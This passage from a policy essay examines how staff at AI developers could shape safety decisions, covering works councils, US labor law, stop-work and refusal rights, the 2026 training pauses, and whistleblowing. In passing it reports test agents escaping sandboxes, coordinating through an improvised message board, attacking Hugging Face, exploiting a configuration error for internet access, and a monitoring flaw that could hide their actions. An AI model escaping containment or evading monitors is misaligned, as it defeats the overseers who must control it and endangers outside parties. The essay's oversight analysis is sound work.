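A rule on who may give a test agent internet access might not count as "conduct" under section 87, because German courts distinguish orderly conduct (how people behave together at work) from work behaviour (how they carry out the job itself). Boemke, in *Übersicht Mitbestimmungsrecht I*, limits the council's right to orderly conduct, and to general rules rather than instructions to an individual.

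The border is hard to predict. According to the University of Göttingen's *Mitbestimmung in sozialen Angelegenheiten II*, the Federal Labour Court ruled in 1986 that works councils have a say over whether staff may listen to the radio at work. According to the same teaching paper, the court's exclusion of measures necessary for the work is disputed. More recently, the court found no such right over a ban on private smartphones during working hours, according to the advisory firm Baker Tilly.

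The Hamburg Labour Court applied the distinction to AI in January 2024. A manufacturer of medical technology had allowed its employees to use ChatGPT and similar tools voluntarily, through private accounts and at their own expense, and had issued guidelines for their use. Its works council sought an injunction to stop this (Fingerle and Schubert, 2024). The court refused, reasoning that instructions on how employees should do their work fall outside co-determination (Loschelder's *Newsletter Arbeitsrecht*, 2024). It also rejected the works council's claims under the provisions on monitoring devices and accident prevention, according to LexBlog.

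On this reasoning, management could probably write an access rule for test agents on its own, because the rule tells engineers how to run a test. A log of which engineer approved which connection is different because it would let the employer monitor its staff. The Hamburg employees used private accounts, but a developer would keep this log on its own systems, so its works council would have a stronger claim. The council might therefore be able to delay the record of who gave an agent access but have no say over the access itself, which is the opposite of what would serve the public.

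German law still has several features worth borrowing. Works councils handle sensitive material under a duty of secrecy, so the employer has less excuse to withhold it. When a council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, the Act treats an expert's advice as necessary. The Act also already covers some interests of people outside the workforce. The council must promote environmental protection in the establishment, and the council and employer can make voluntary agreements on the company's environmental policy. Legislators could add model risk to the councils' responsibilities in the same way.

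Covington's *Works council rights in AI implementation projects* (2026) cites Article 26(7) of the EU's AI Act, which requires employers to inform the works council before they put a high-risk AI system into use in the workplace. This rule covers AI that a company uses around its own employees, so a developer's staff would learn little from it about a model that is still in training.

### Why American companies cannot simply set up a committee

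In the United States, a developer that created its own staff committee could violate Section 8(a)(2) of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which forbids an employer to dominate a "labor organization", interfere in its formation or support it financially. Congress wanted to stop companies from creating unions they controlled to keep out independent ones.

The definition of a labor organization is very broad. *Employers, be careful with those employee groups*, a guide by the law firm Shawe Rosenthal, quotes the definition, under which any employee representation committee qualifies if employees take part and it exists, even partly, for "dealing with employers" on grievances, wages, hours, conditions of work and a few related subjects. The committee does not need membership fees, officers or a contract to qualify.

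The best-known case began at Electromation, a maker of electrical components with about 200 employees. VanHofwegen reports in *Electromation, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* that 68 of them signed a letter protesting changes to wages and attendance bonuses. The company created "action committees" on five subjects and posted sign-up sheets. Employees resisted the idea at first, but management pressed until they accepted it.

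At about the same time, in January 1989, some employees contacted the Teamsters union. Multinational Monitor (1993) reports that the union demanded recognition in February, lost an election on 31 March, and then complained about the committees to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the Act. In 1992 the NLRB ruled that the committees were a labor organization and that the company had dominated it. A federal appeals court upheld the NLRB's order in 1994, in an opinion by Judge Will.

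Employers may still talk to their employees. In 1959, the Supreme Court noted that the order before it did not forbid discussion of matters of mutual interest. A legal problem arises when selected employees repeatedly make proposals on behalf of others, and management responds to them, in a body that management controls.

In 2015 T-Mobile created T-Voice, a network of employees it chose to collect complaints and suggestions from call-centre colleagues. The NLRB first dismissed the union's charge that T-Mobile had dominated a labor organization, because T-Voice had not adopted proposals as a group. An appeals court sent the case back in 2021. According to Bloomberg Law's *T-Mobile’s ‘T-Voice’ Program Violates Labor Law, Court Agrees*, the board then decided 2–1 that proposals from members acting as employee representatives were enough. The dissenting member thought T-Voice had made too few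 proposals to count as a pattern. The appeals court upheld the new decision on 12 January 2024 (NLRB, 2024). T-Mobile had to disband the programme.

There seems to be no ruling on a committee that deals with AI model risk. A developer would argue that an agent's internet access concerns the product and the public rather than working conditions. This argument is decent if the committee discusses nothing else. But the appeals court noted in the T-Mobile case that a labor organization need only exist "in part" to deal with working conditions (Garcia and Randolph 2024, majority opinion and dissent respectively). Internal safety rules soon involve those conditions. A committee that discussed who faces discipline for breaking the access rule, or how many nights an engineer has to be on call, would probably fall under the Act.

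The developer could also design the committee so that it doesn't "deal with" management, but the groups in the following examples were lawful largely because they had so little influence. Midpage, a legal research service, lists rulings from the 1990s that allowed brainstorming, information gathering and suggestion boxes, as well as a committee that only screened employees' suggestions and passed them on. Venable (1995), a law firm, describes a hospital nurses' committee that was found lawful because the evidence did not show a pattern of dealing with the hospital on employment issues.

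Another way to avoid the problem is to give the committee more power rather than less. In a 1993 case about safety committees at a du Pont chemical plant, the board ruled against the company but indicated that a committee would not be "dealing with" management if it could decide matters by majority vote and managers were in the minority. An eight-seat committee with four managers would not qualify, because the managers could block any decision.

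American law thus most restricts the arrangement a well-meaning company would probably try first, a committee that management sets up, funds and listens to. If the committee is a labor organization, even the support that British regulations require, such as training and facilities, can count against an American employer. An independent union avoids this problem. Employees could also form their own association and ask the company to meet it, provided the company did not run or fund it.

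### A committee at work: a hypothetical example

The following example is hypothetical. A London developer with 800 staff has voluntarily agreed to a safety committee of four elected employees and the four managers who run research, security, infrastructure and product. Staff elect their members by secret ballot for two years, one each from the evaluation teams, the on-call engineers, the security staff and everyone else. Contractors can vote in these elections. A rule on what test agents may reach on the internet needs five of the committee's eight votes to take effect.

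A workforce of 800 would need at least 20 representatives under the offshore limit of 40 people per constituency. Meetings would be much easier with four representatives, but each would have to represent about 200 colleagues.

Management drafts a rule that lets a team leader give a test agent live internet access for as long as the test lasts. The elected members want the rule to require a second approver from another team, end access automatically after 24 hours, and bar access while monitoring is off. Until the committee decides, agents may use only cached pages.

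| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Management sends the draft rule and supporting documents |
| 3 | Elected members list anything missing, and the clock stops until they receive it |
| 10 | They submit objections and amendments after speaking to staff in private |
| 13 | Managers answer each objection in writing |
| 15 | The committee meets and votes |
| 20 | After a tie, it votes again with an outside chair |
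| 21 | The rule takes effect, and all staff receive the text, the vote and both sides' reasons |
| 35 | The company publishes a version without details that could help an attacker |
| 111 | The committee reviews the rule after 90 days in force |

The documents include the safety case for the tests, the safety team's unedited comments, and a list of tests that run without monitoring. They also list every time an agent had live access in the past six months, who approved it, and every alert or near miss, including what the on-call staff did. At OpenAI in early July 2026, such a list might have shown the May sighting of the message board next to the June alert. Members read the most sensitive passages on a company computer and cannot take copies.

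If agents kept broad access during the discussion, managers could get their way by prolonging it. The interim rule limits agents to cached pages, which gives managers a reason to send the documents on time. Elected members who like the restriction could stall instead, so the timetable binds both sides. The head of security can also cut off access at any hour without a vote, since the committee's agreement is needed only to loosen the restrictions.

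On day 15, all four managers vote for the original draft and all four elected members vote against it. The amended draft also gets four votes. If the senior manager had a casting vote, the arrangement would amount to consultation, since the managers could pass anything they agreed on. If a tie defeated the proposal, the elected members could keep the interim rule indefinitely.

The company has adopted the German solution instead. A retired aviation regulator, whom both sides accepted in advance, hears them argue the matter again. She agrees that a team under deadline pressure should not approve its own access, but she thinks a 24-hour limit would interrupt long tests unnecessarily. The elected members change the limit to 72 hours, and the amended rule passes five votes to four on day 20.

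Real votes might not always split between management and employee representatives. The head of security might welcome a second approver, and an engineer whose constituents are tired of waiting for permissions might vote with management.

By the review on day 111, engineers have made 140 requests. The approvers have refused 12, and the median wait has been two hours. In three cases somebody opened the connection and asked for approval afterwards, twice at night when no second approver was on duty. The committee adds a night approver and asks the managers to look into the third case. If the committee had not held the review, the rule would have expired and agents would have gone back to cached pages.

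### How the committee could fail

Management could probably defeat the committee most easily, while still following its procedure, by burying information or providing it late. It could send 600 pages on day 0 with the one relevant near miss in an appendix, or hand over a missing log on the morning of the vote. Stopping the clock helps only if the elected members know what to ask for. Sometimes the managers don't know either. The leaders of OpenAI's July response had missed a message board themselves, so they could hardly have briefed a committee about it. Private conversations with on-call staff give the elected members a second source. The members need paid time for these conversations, and technical advice from someone who does not report to the managers on the committee.

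Elected members can also lose their independence without being threatened. They may own shares, hope for promotion, or come to enjoy their access to senior people. German law forbids employers to favour or punish works council members because of their office, including in their career development. A developer could adopt the same rule and have somebody outside the management line check members' pay and promotions. It should also consider who draws the constituencies, which on oil platforms is the manager's job. Under the same arrangement, an AI executive could group the most worried team with a much larger and more contented one.

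Capture by the voters is harder to prevent. The employees who elect the representative may find safety rules irritating, particularly when their bonuses depend on finishing a test, so a member who votes for looser access may be representing them faithfully. Nobody on this committee represents the customers and strangers whom an escaped agent could harm, and the outside chair votes only to break a tie.

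Leaks could hurt people too. A near-miss report may contain a working method of attack, and a rumour about a delayed model can move a share price. One serious leak would give management a good reason to send much less detailed documents next time. But an accusation of leaking can be a pretext for removing an inconvenient employee, which is how Balesni, Korbak and Wang see their dismissal from OpenAI. If management alone could judge such an accusation against an elected member, every member would have to weigh the risk of removal before asking an awkward question.

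Under the German Act, the duty of secrecy covers business secrets that the employer has expressly declared confidential. The duty continues after a member leaves office, but it doesn't stop members from discussing the material with one another. An employer could still try to label everything confidential, so the hypothetical company should let its outside chair remove unjustified labels. It should also need her agreement before dismissing an elected member for a leak.

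## The power to stop or refuse work

The hypothetical London committee takes 15 days to reach its first vote, which is far too slow for an engineer who sees a test agent reach the internet at night. Some laws let workers stop work in an emergency and argue about it afterwards. Stop-work authority is the power to halt an activity immediately, pending review. A right to refuse is narrower because it protects one person who declines a task on grounds of danger or conscience, and the work may continue without her.

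### Sweden and Norway

A Swedish safety representative can halt work that poses a serious and immediate threat to someone's life or health. Under the procedure in the Swedish Work Environment Authority's *Suspension of work by safety representatives*, she tells the employer that she has stopped the work and why. If she does this orally, she must also keep a written note of it.

If the employer agrees that there is a danger, it fixes the problem, preferably together with her, and work resumes when she agrees that it is safe. Nobody has to involve the authority. If the employer disagrees, it calls the authority, which normally inspects the workplace the same day or the next and sometimes decides by telephone. The authority either prohibits the work or lets it resume immediately. Either side can appeal the decision to an administrative court within three weeks.

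When work has been stopped, the employer has to persuade an inspector that it should resume, which gives the employer a strong reason to call one quickly. In consultation, work continues while the representative tries to persuade the employer.

For slower hazards, the safety representative first asks the employer to act and can then ask the Swedish Work Environment Authority to intervene, according to the authority's *Request for action on working conditions and working hours*. OpenAI's practice of running hacking tests without its usual monitoring was a slower hazard until an agent escaped.

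Norway's rule, published by the Norwegian Labour Inspection Authority as *Section 6-3. The safety representative's right to halt dangerous work*, lets a representative halt work if she considers employees' lives or health to be in immediate danger and there is no other way to avert it. She may stop only as much work as she thinks necessary, and must report the halt and her reason to the employer without delay. The halt lasts until the Authority decides. *Safety representative*, a staff guide from the Norwegian university NTNU, advises her to speak to the local senior representative first if she can. It also states that only the Authority can end a stoppage, so at NTNU a manager and a representative can't settle the matter between themselves as they could in Sweden.

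Section 6-3 also frees the representative from liability for any loss the halt causes the company. Without that protection, few representatives would stop an expensive process on their own judgement. Neither the Norwegian section nor the Swedish guide contains a rule on pay during a halt or a penalty for misuse.

### Canada

The *Canada Labour Code* gives every employee in federally regulated industries, such as airlines and railways, a right to refuse dangerous work. A baggage handler, for example, can refuse to use a loading belt if she has reasonable cause to believe that it endangers her or another employee. The Code's definition of danger, as quoted by the federal public-sector union PSAC, covers a threat to life or health that is "imminent or serious", whereas Swedish law requires the threat to be both.

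The handler reports her refusal to the employer, who must investigate in her presence and write a report. If the employer finds no danger and she disagrees, she can keep refusing. The workplace committee then sends one employee member and one employer member to investigate and make recommendations to the employer, who decides again. If she still disagrees, the case goes to a federal official, who investigates unless it is trivial, in bad faith or better suited to another procedure. She must return to the belt if the official declines the case or finds no danger, but she has 10 days to appeal a finding of no danger. The law requires both workplace investigations to start "immediately" but sets no deadline in hours or days for the official's ruling.

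While the official investigates, the employer can give her other reasonable work. It can put a colleague on the belt only if he is qualified, he knows that she refused and why, and the employer has reasonable grounds to think he will be safe. An AI developer could easily copy this rule. A manager who gave a refused test to another engineer would have to pass on the first engineer's reasons, and the second engineer might then refuse too.

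The employer pays everyone affected by the stoppage until work resumes or the shift ends. It must also pay the next shift unless it gives those workers at least an hour's notice not to come in. It can reclaim the money only if the handler has exhausted every appeal and is found to have known she had no grounds to refuse. PSAC-NCR (2025), a flowchart from the union's branch in the capital region, lists disciplinary action as a further sanction for abuse, which does not include honest mistakes.

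The right to refuse doesn't apply if refusing would put another person directly in danger, or if the danger is a normal condition of the job. On a ship or aircraft in operation, the person in charge decides whether an employee may stop work. Similar limits would make sense at an AI developer, where an on-call engineer shouldn't be able to refuse to help contain an escaped agent.

### California's refineries

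On 6 August 2012, Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, had a chemical release and a fire. CalChamber Alert's *Oil Refineries Focus of New Process Safety Management Regulation* describes how a state working group then recommended changes. The resulting rule, on the California Department of Industrial Relations website, has applied since October 2017. It gives two powers to every worker and a third to the operator in charge of a unit.

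Any worker, including a contractor's employee, may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm. Any worker may also recommend that the qualified operator in charge of a unit shut it down, partly or completely, because of a process safety hazard. The operator may order that shutdown without asking a manager. The employer must document every shutdown and every recommendation to shut down, so an investigator can later see which recommendations the operator rejected.

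More people must take part in restarting a process than in stopping it. After a partial or unplanned shutdown, the employer must complete a safety review before it brings highly hazardous materials back into the process. Experienced operating or maintenance employees take part in the review, and an operator who currently works in the unit serves as the employee representative. The stop-work provisions themselves set no time limit, pay rule or penalty for misuse.

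California held a hearing in January 2026 on a revision to the rule, after settling two lawsuits brought by an oil industry association. By July, it had not published an effective date for the revision. The revision would change who counts as an employee representative and how employees take part, according to the California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*.

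The operator's power is the most useful of these as a model for AI. The Scandinavian and Canadian powers depend on danger to people at work, so an engineer could rarely use them against an agent that threatens another company's servers. The operator, who knows the unit and is already there, can act on a hazard in the process without first showing that a particular colleague is about to get hurt.

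### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped important work in 2026, and their pauses show who holds this power at AI developers now.

| Pause | What stopped | How long | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | At first, frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use internet tools; also reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks for the reinforcement learning, longer for other work | Each job had to meet new security rules |
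| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | 11 days | Repairs, after OpenAI's own agents had attacked its defences |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of the next frontier model | At least six weeks, until January | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress on security |

The first pause followed the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that staff reviewed the halted jobs one by one, and that safety and alignment work had priority for the move to the more secure systems. On 18 August, the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. The post does not identify who ordered the pause or who approved the restarts.

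The second pause began after a research model used a configuration error on 20 September to get limited internet access. Before ending the 11-day pause on 1 October, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its research systems. The agents escaped sandboxes and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which the company then fixed, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

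OpenAI also had to improve its means of stopping work. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's "kill switch" had failed. By November, OpenAI had a "Control Room" that cuts off further model output from a research job within 35 seconds of an order. It is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own off switch. This makes it much more practical to give many people the power to stop work, because an engineer needn't know how to shut down somebody else's experiment.

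No incident preceded Anthropic's pause in pretraining. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that "we" had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller internal research continued and that Amodei said he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

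Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when pre-training starts. The blogger does believe that Anthropic moved something, because its share prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. But Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough.

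The same post describes an automatic stop. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. This spares staff the awkwardness of asking for a delay, but Anthropic still decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt.

As far as outsiders can tell, management made the large decisions in all three cases. Neither company has drawn attention to any formal role for staff in ordering or ending a pause. Staff at OpenAI do have a recorded role in smaller stops, because the 30-minute rule for severe alerts applies to its safety, security and research teams. It is less clear who decides when work resumes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company's judgements about whether its protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen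 by the board's safety committee. The word "may" leaves open whether anyone outside the research organisation must agree before a run restarts.

### When halting pays

A simple calculation shows why it matters who decides. The figures are illustrative. Suppose a two-day halt to a training run costs $4 million in idle computers and lost time, a real breach would do $200 million of harm, and the halt would prevent all of it. Halting pays if the chance of a real breach, *p*, is high enough that

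*p* × $200 million > $4 million, so *p* > 2%.

Now suppose the company would bear only a tenth of the harm, $20 million, in compensation and lost customers. Outsiders would bear the rest. For the company, halting pays if

*p* × $20 million > $4 million, so *p* > 20%.

When the probability of harm is between 2% and 20%, halting the run is good for society but bad for the company. At 10%, a halt costs $4 million and prevents an expected $20 million of harm, but saves the company only $2 million. A chief executive who cared only about profit would therefore let the run continue, even after judging the risk correctly.

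Competition can widen the gap between the company's threshold and society's. OpenAI has said that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. If losing ground to rivals raised the company's cost from $4 million to $10 million, its threshold would rise to 50%. Society's threshold would rise much less, because rivals would gain most of what the company lost when customers switched.

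So the person responsible for revenue should not be the only one who can halt a run. But other employees would not necessarily do better. An engineer bears almost none of the $200 million, and she may lose a bonus or her manager's goodwill if she raises a false alarm. If she thought only of her own interests, she might wait for even stronger evidence than the company would. Giving her the power helps if she cares about the people outside and the rules protect her when she is wrong, as the Norwegian exemption from liability and the Canadian rule on honest mistakes do. Large shareholdings have the opposite effect.

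The length of the halt also matters. If costs rise in proportion to time, stopping for one hour costs about $83,000. If an hour is enough to find out whether the breach is real and contain it, halting is worthwhile above a chance of about 0.04% for society and 0.4% for the company. Restarting a large run probably has fixed costs, which would raise both percentages. Even a company that considers only its own interests should therefore let any engineer on a run stop it briefly. The conflict begins if the hour ends without an answer. Somebody without a stake in the launch date should then decide whether the halt continues, such as the outside chair in the London example or an inspector, if a law provided for one.

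### False alarms, tactical halts and weak information

An engineer who halts work when the chance of a breach is exactly 2% will be wrong 49 times out of 50. Halting is still justified under the calculation, because fifty halts cost $200 million, as much as the breach they prevent. But she has about a two-in-three chance of being wrong 20 times in a row, and few managers would see that record as a sign of good judgement. A developer that gives its staff this power should tell managers in advance how many false alarms to expect.

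Figures on how often Scandinavian representatives stop work and how often inspectors uphold their decisions would be useful, but the Swedish authority's guide gives none. A low rate of upheld stoppages would not prove that representatives misuse the power, and a high rate might mean that they wait until the danger is obvious.

Frequent halts can still do damage. At $4 million each, one a week would cost $208 million a year, and repeated false alarms may lead staff to start dismissing them. Better information reduces the number of halts without raising the threshold. In another illustrative example, 10 of 10,000 test runs involve a real breach. A monitor catches nine of them but also flags 5% of the harmless runs, about 500. Only 9 of about 509 alerts, or 1.8%, are real, so a two-day halt after every alert isn't quite worth its cost. If a quick second check cuts false alerts to 1% of harmless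 runs and still catches the nine breaches, about 8% of the remaining alerts are real. Halting is then clearly worthwhile for society, though still not for the company.

The engineer may also lack information that her colleagues have. OpenAI's responders in July did not know what another team had seen in May, and a stronger right to halt work would not have changed that. She also cannot react to something the monitors miss. METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). People with the power to stop a run therefore need access to its logs and to earlier alerts on related runs.

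Staff could also abuse the power to halt a run. Because a halt would cost $2 million a day, staff could threaten one in a pay dispute, and a researcher might be tempted to use one to delay a rival team. The Canadian penalty of lost wages would be tiny compared with that cost, so deterrence would depend mostly on discipline. But if management alone decides who acted in bad faith, it can punish an honest engineer whose halt was inconvenient. An independent panel could decide instead, using the Canadian test of whether the engineer knew she had no grounds.

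Ruling quickly on each halt would probably deter tactical halts better than punishment. If someone outside the team reviews every halt within four hours, an unjustified one costs about $330,000 instead of $4 million and gives the person who called it much less leverage. Norway's limit on the scope of a halt also helps, because an engineer worried about one agent's internet access could cut that connection without stopping the rest of the run.

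### Refusing on grounds of conscience

If an engineer stops a test because its sandbox leaks, other people can check whether it does. An engineer who refuses to adapt a model for choosing military targets may agree that the sandbox is secure but object to the purpose of the work, and an inspection can't show that objection to be mistaken.

The two kinds of refusal therefore need different rules. A halt for danger should stop the activity for everybody until someone repairs the fault. A refusal of conscience should excuse only the person who makes it, for as long as the project lasts. Staff at Google DeepMind have demanded a right to refuse on grounds of conscience, which they call moral refusal. Canada's statutory right to refuse dangerous work would not cover this, because it depends on danger to employees. The Canadian rules on alternative work would still be useful, since a right of conscience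 means little if the employer can respond by leaving the objector with nothing to do.

The right to refuse work on grounds of conscience protects the public much less than stop-work authority does, because if one engineer out of forty steps aside, the other thirty-nine can finish the job. A company could reasonably ask employees to give notice of a conscientious objection before a project starts, but it could not reasonably ask for advance notice of a leak.

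Some engineers believe that training any more capable model is too dangerous, a claim no inspector could settle in a day. Christiano estimates a 15% risk of catastrophe within three years. That is well above the 2% threshold, and the harm would far exceed $200 million, but his estimate concerns a rapid acceleration of AI in general. Someone who shared his view might feel entitled to halt every large run, even though stopping one run at one company might barely change the risk.

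Stop-work authority should therefore require a specific fault in the current run that one person could repair and another could check. An engineer with a broader worry can argue for stricter rules, or refuse to take part as a matter of conscience. Canada similarly excludes dangers that are a normal condition of employment from its right to refuse work. A developer could abuse that exception by calling every weakness normal, so its safety case should list the accepted risks before the run begins. Anything beyond that list would then be grounds to stop.

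## Reporting channels and freedom to speak

Stop-work authority doesn't help an engineer whose concern isn't a fault in the current run. She may think the company runs too many tests without monitoring, or that a manager dismissed an alert last month. She has to tell someone, and it matters how that person responds and whom else she may tell if they do nothing.

### A report's route through the company

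A team at OpenAI saw agents using an improvised message board in late May 2026, about six weeks before agents attacked Hugging Face. Suppose an engineer on that team had made a formal report on 28 May.

An engineer who sees test agents swapping messages first has to decide where to report it. Company hotlines exist mainly for misconduct such as fraud or harassment, and in this case nobody has obviously misbehaved. The engineer might well treat it as a software fault and file a ticket, which then goes to whoever maintains the software. A developer can avoid this by having one entry point for both near misses and misconduct, and letting the recipient classify each report. A single entry point also makes reporting feel less like accusing a colleague.

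An employee reporting a problem might prefer not to give her name. But if only six people had opened the log she describes, her manager would have a one-in-six chance of identifying her by guessing at random, and a much better chance if she had already mentioned the problem at lunch. An outside firm can run the mailbox, remove identifying details and pass the investigator's questions back to her. Without those follow-up questions, an anonymous report of a technical problem often has too little detail to act on. She also has to believe that she will stay anonymous, because she is unlikely to enter her concerns into a form on a company laptop if she feels watched. Liguori, an engineer who left Google DeepMind in October, told the BBC that staff there feel watched, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Google replied that it has dedicated reporting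 channels and strict policies against retaliation.

Next, somebody has to decide how urgent the report is and who should deal with it. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, describes a failure at this stage in his essay *why i left google deepmind* (2026). He opposed a deal to supply AI to the American military and sent a proposal to Demis Hassabis, then the chief executive. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, and Turner says it sat unattended until Google signed the deal. This is only one side's account, but it shows how a report can reach a chief executive and still be neglected, because forwarding it to the right department looks like dealing with it. It would help if companies assigned each report to a named person, set a deadline, and gave a written reason whenever they decided to do nothing.

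The investigator should not answer to anyone whose decision is in question. Anthropic's alternative channel, an executive outside the Responsible Scaling Officer's chain of command, works for a complaint about the officer. It does not work for a complaint about a launch date that the chief executive chose, because every employee ultimately reports to the chief executive. In that case, the investigator has to come from the board or from outside the company.

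The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires an employer to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. Under these limits, the employer would have had to acknowledge the engineer's report of 28 May by 4 June and give feedback by 4 September, which was after the attack began on 11 July. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires monthly updates on the reports it covers, so the first would have been due around 28 June, the day after a monitoring tool raised an alert about the same message board. An investigator preparing that update might have connected the alert to the engineer's report.

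SB 53 also requires large developers to share reports, and their responses to them, with officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding anyone a report accuses. Quarterly updates are frequent enough for spotting patterns, but if the directors had met in mid-May, a report made two weeks later could have waited until mid-August. The investigator therefore needs a way to reach a director the same day.

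Closing the case is the last step inside the company and probably the easiest to abuse. If the company says only "We looked into it," the engineer who reported the problem can't tell whether the investigator understood it. She should get written reasons and one chance to challenge them before someone who hasn't worked on the case. If she wants to stay anonymous, an elected safety representative could keep pursuing the matter under their own name. If that fails too, the engineer can only give up or go outside the company.

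### What companies publish, and whether staff trust it

By July 2025, OpenAI was the only one of six leading AI developers to have published its whistleblowing policy, and it did so only after a public row over its exit agreements. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral had not published theirs. None of the six released figures on how many reports it received or what came of them. A coalition of whistleblowing and AI organisations was then asking all six to publish both their policies and these figures.

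Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy publicly describes a channel for reporting breaches of the policy, but the channel covers only that policy. Google has described its channels in general terms, saying in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* that they cover concerns "ranging from business ethics to misconduct". The statement does not make clear where an engineer should take a concern about a test that is legal and ethical but badly monitored. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required developers to tell the staff it covers about their rights, but it does not require developers to publish their internal policies.

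Whistleblower advocates who interviewed insiders at AI developers in 2025 found that many did not know, understand or trust their company's system. One felt uncomfortable even asking how it worked. Another expected subtle consequences for reporting, rather than being fired. These interviews can't show how common such views are, and people with a grievance are probably more willing to talk to advocates. Still, a company confident in its channel could run an anonymous survey and publish the result.

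Most whistleblowers seem to report internally first. About three-quarters of the people who received whistleblower awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, had first raised the matter inside their companies. The figure excludes people whose companies fixed the problem, so it is weak evidence of how often internal channels work.

The best evidence on that comes from the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020). They obtained anonymised records from NAVEX Global, which runs reporting hotlines for other companies. The records covered more than 1.2 million internal reports by employees of American listed companies. Stubben and Welch compared how heavily each company's staff used its internal reporting system with the lawsuits and government fines it later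 faced.

Companies with more internal reports had less legal trouble later. An increase of one standard deviation in reporting (roughly the step from an average company to one with more reports than five-sixths of its peers) was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower total settlement amounts over the next three years.

The study doesn't prove that reports prevent lawsuits, because Stubben and Welch did not assign hotlines to companies at random. A well-run company may both encourage its staff to speak and break fewer laws. The finding also may not extend to the disasters that worry AI developers, which are rare or have never happened, whereas lawsuits are common enough to count. But I think it's safe to conclude that a low number of reports is no reason for a developer to boast. If its channel received two reports last year, its staff may have had little to report, or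 they may have stopped bothering to report problems.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Employees who leave an AI company in frustration may have signed away the right to explain why. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the equity at stake made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

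Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the provision. OpenAI dropped it and released most former employees from their promises. Even if nobody lost equity, people who signed because they feared losing it had kept quiet.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them were anonymous. They asked developers for four commitments:

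1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, or punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will let current and former staff raise concerns publicly and with those same bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets.
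4. It will not retaliate against people who share confidential information about risks in public after other processes have failed.

The fourth demand goes furthest because it would excuse some breaches of confidentiality. The signatories accepted that a company could object to immediate publication if it had an adequate anonymous reporting process. Staff therefore have much less reason to go to the press if their company builds a channel they trust.

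### The dispute at Google DeepMind

Two years later, an argument about military work led staff at Google DeepMind in London to discover a clause in some of their own contracts that conflicted with the first of these demands. In April 2026 Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI models in classified settings for "any lawful government purpose". The Pentagon contract restricts domestic mass surveillance, and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, objected that Google seemed to have no right to veto particular uses and could see little of how the Pentagon used its models.

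Kirsch signed a confidentiality agreement with a non-disparagement clause in 2024. In September 2026 he complained about the clause in a formal protected disclosure, but he says nothing changed. He resigned in early October over Google's military work, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned later that month. She had joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids, Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. She left over the Pentagon deal and Project Nimbus, a contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Fears of a future catastrophe were not among her reasons. On 21 October she told the BBC, "In principle I'm not allowed to criticise Google for the duration of my life." The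 same day, Kirsch posted the text of his clause online. He wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for protected disclosures.

Colleagues then checked their own contracts, and some found the same wording. Dozens discussed the clause on an internal messaging platform, where some criticised it and others posted an emoji reading "1984", a reference to George Orwell's novel. Two employees spoke anonymously to *The Washington Post*, and one said that the public often learns about harms and potential harms only from insiders (Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*).

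On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had recently removed the part that applied after employment ended from its terms for new hires. Neither step changed the contracts that existing staff had signed. The employees wanted Google to delete the clause from those too, NDTV reported.

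| Who | What the contract forbids | What Google has said |
|---|---|---|
| Existing employee with the old clause | Criticism now and for life | It won't enforce the clause once she leaves |
| Former employee with the old clause | Criticism for life | It won't enforce the clause |
| New hire | Criticism while employed | Nobody will be bound after leaving |

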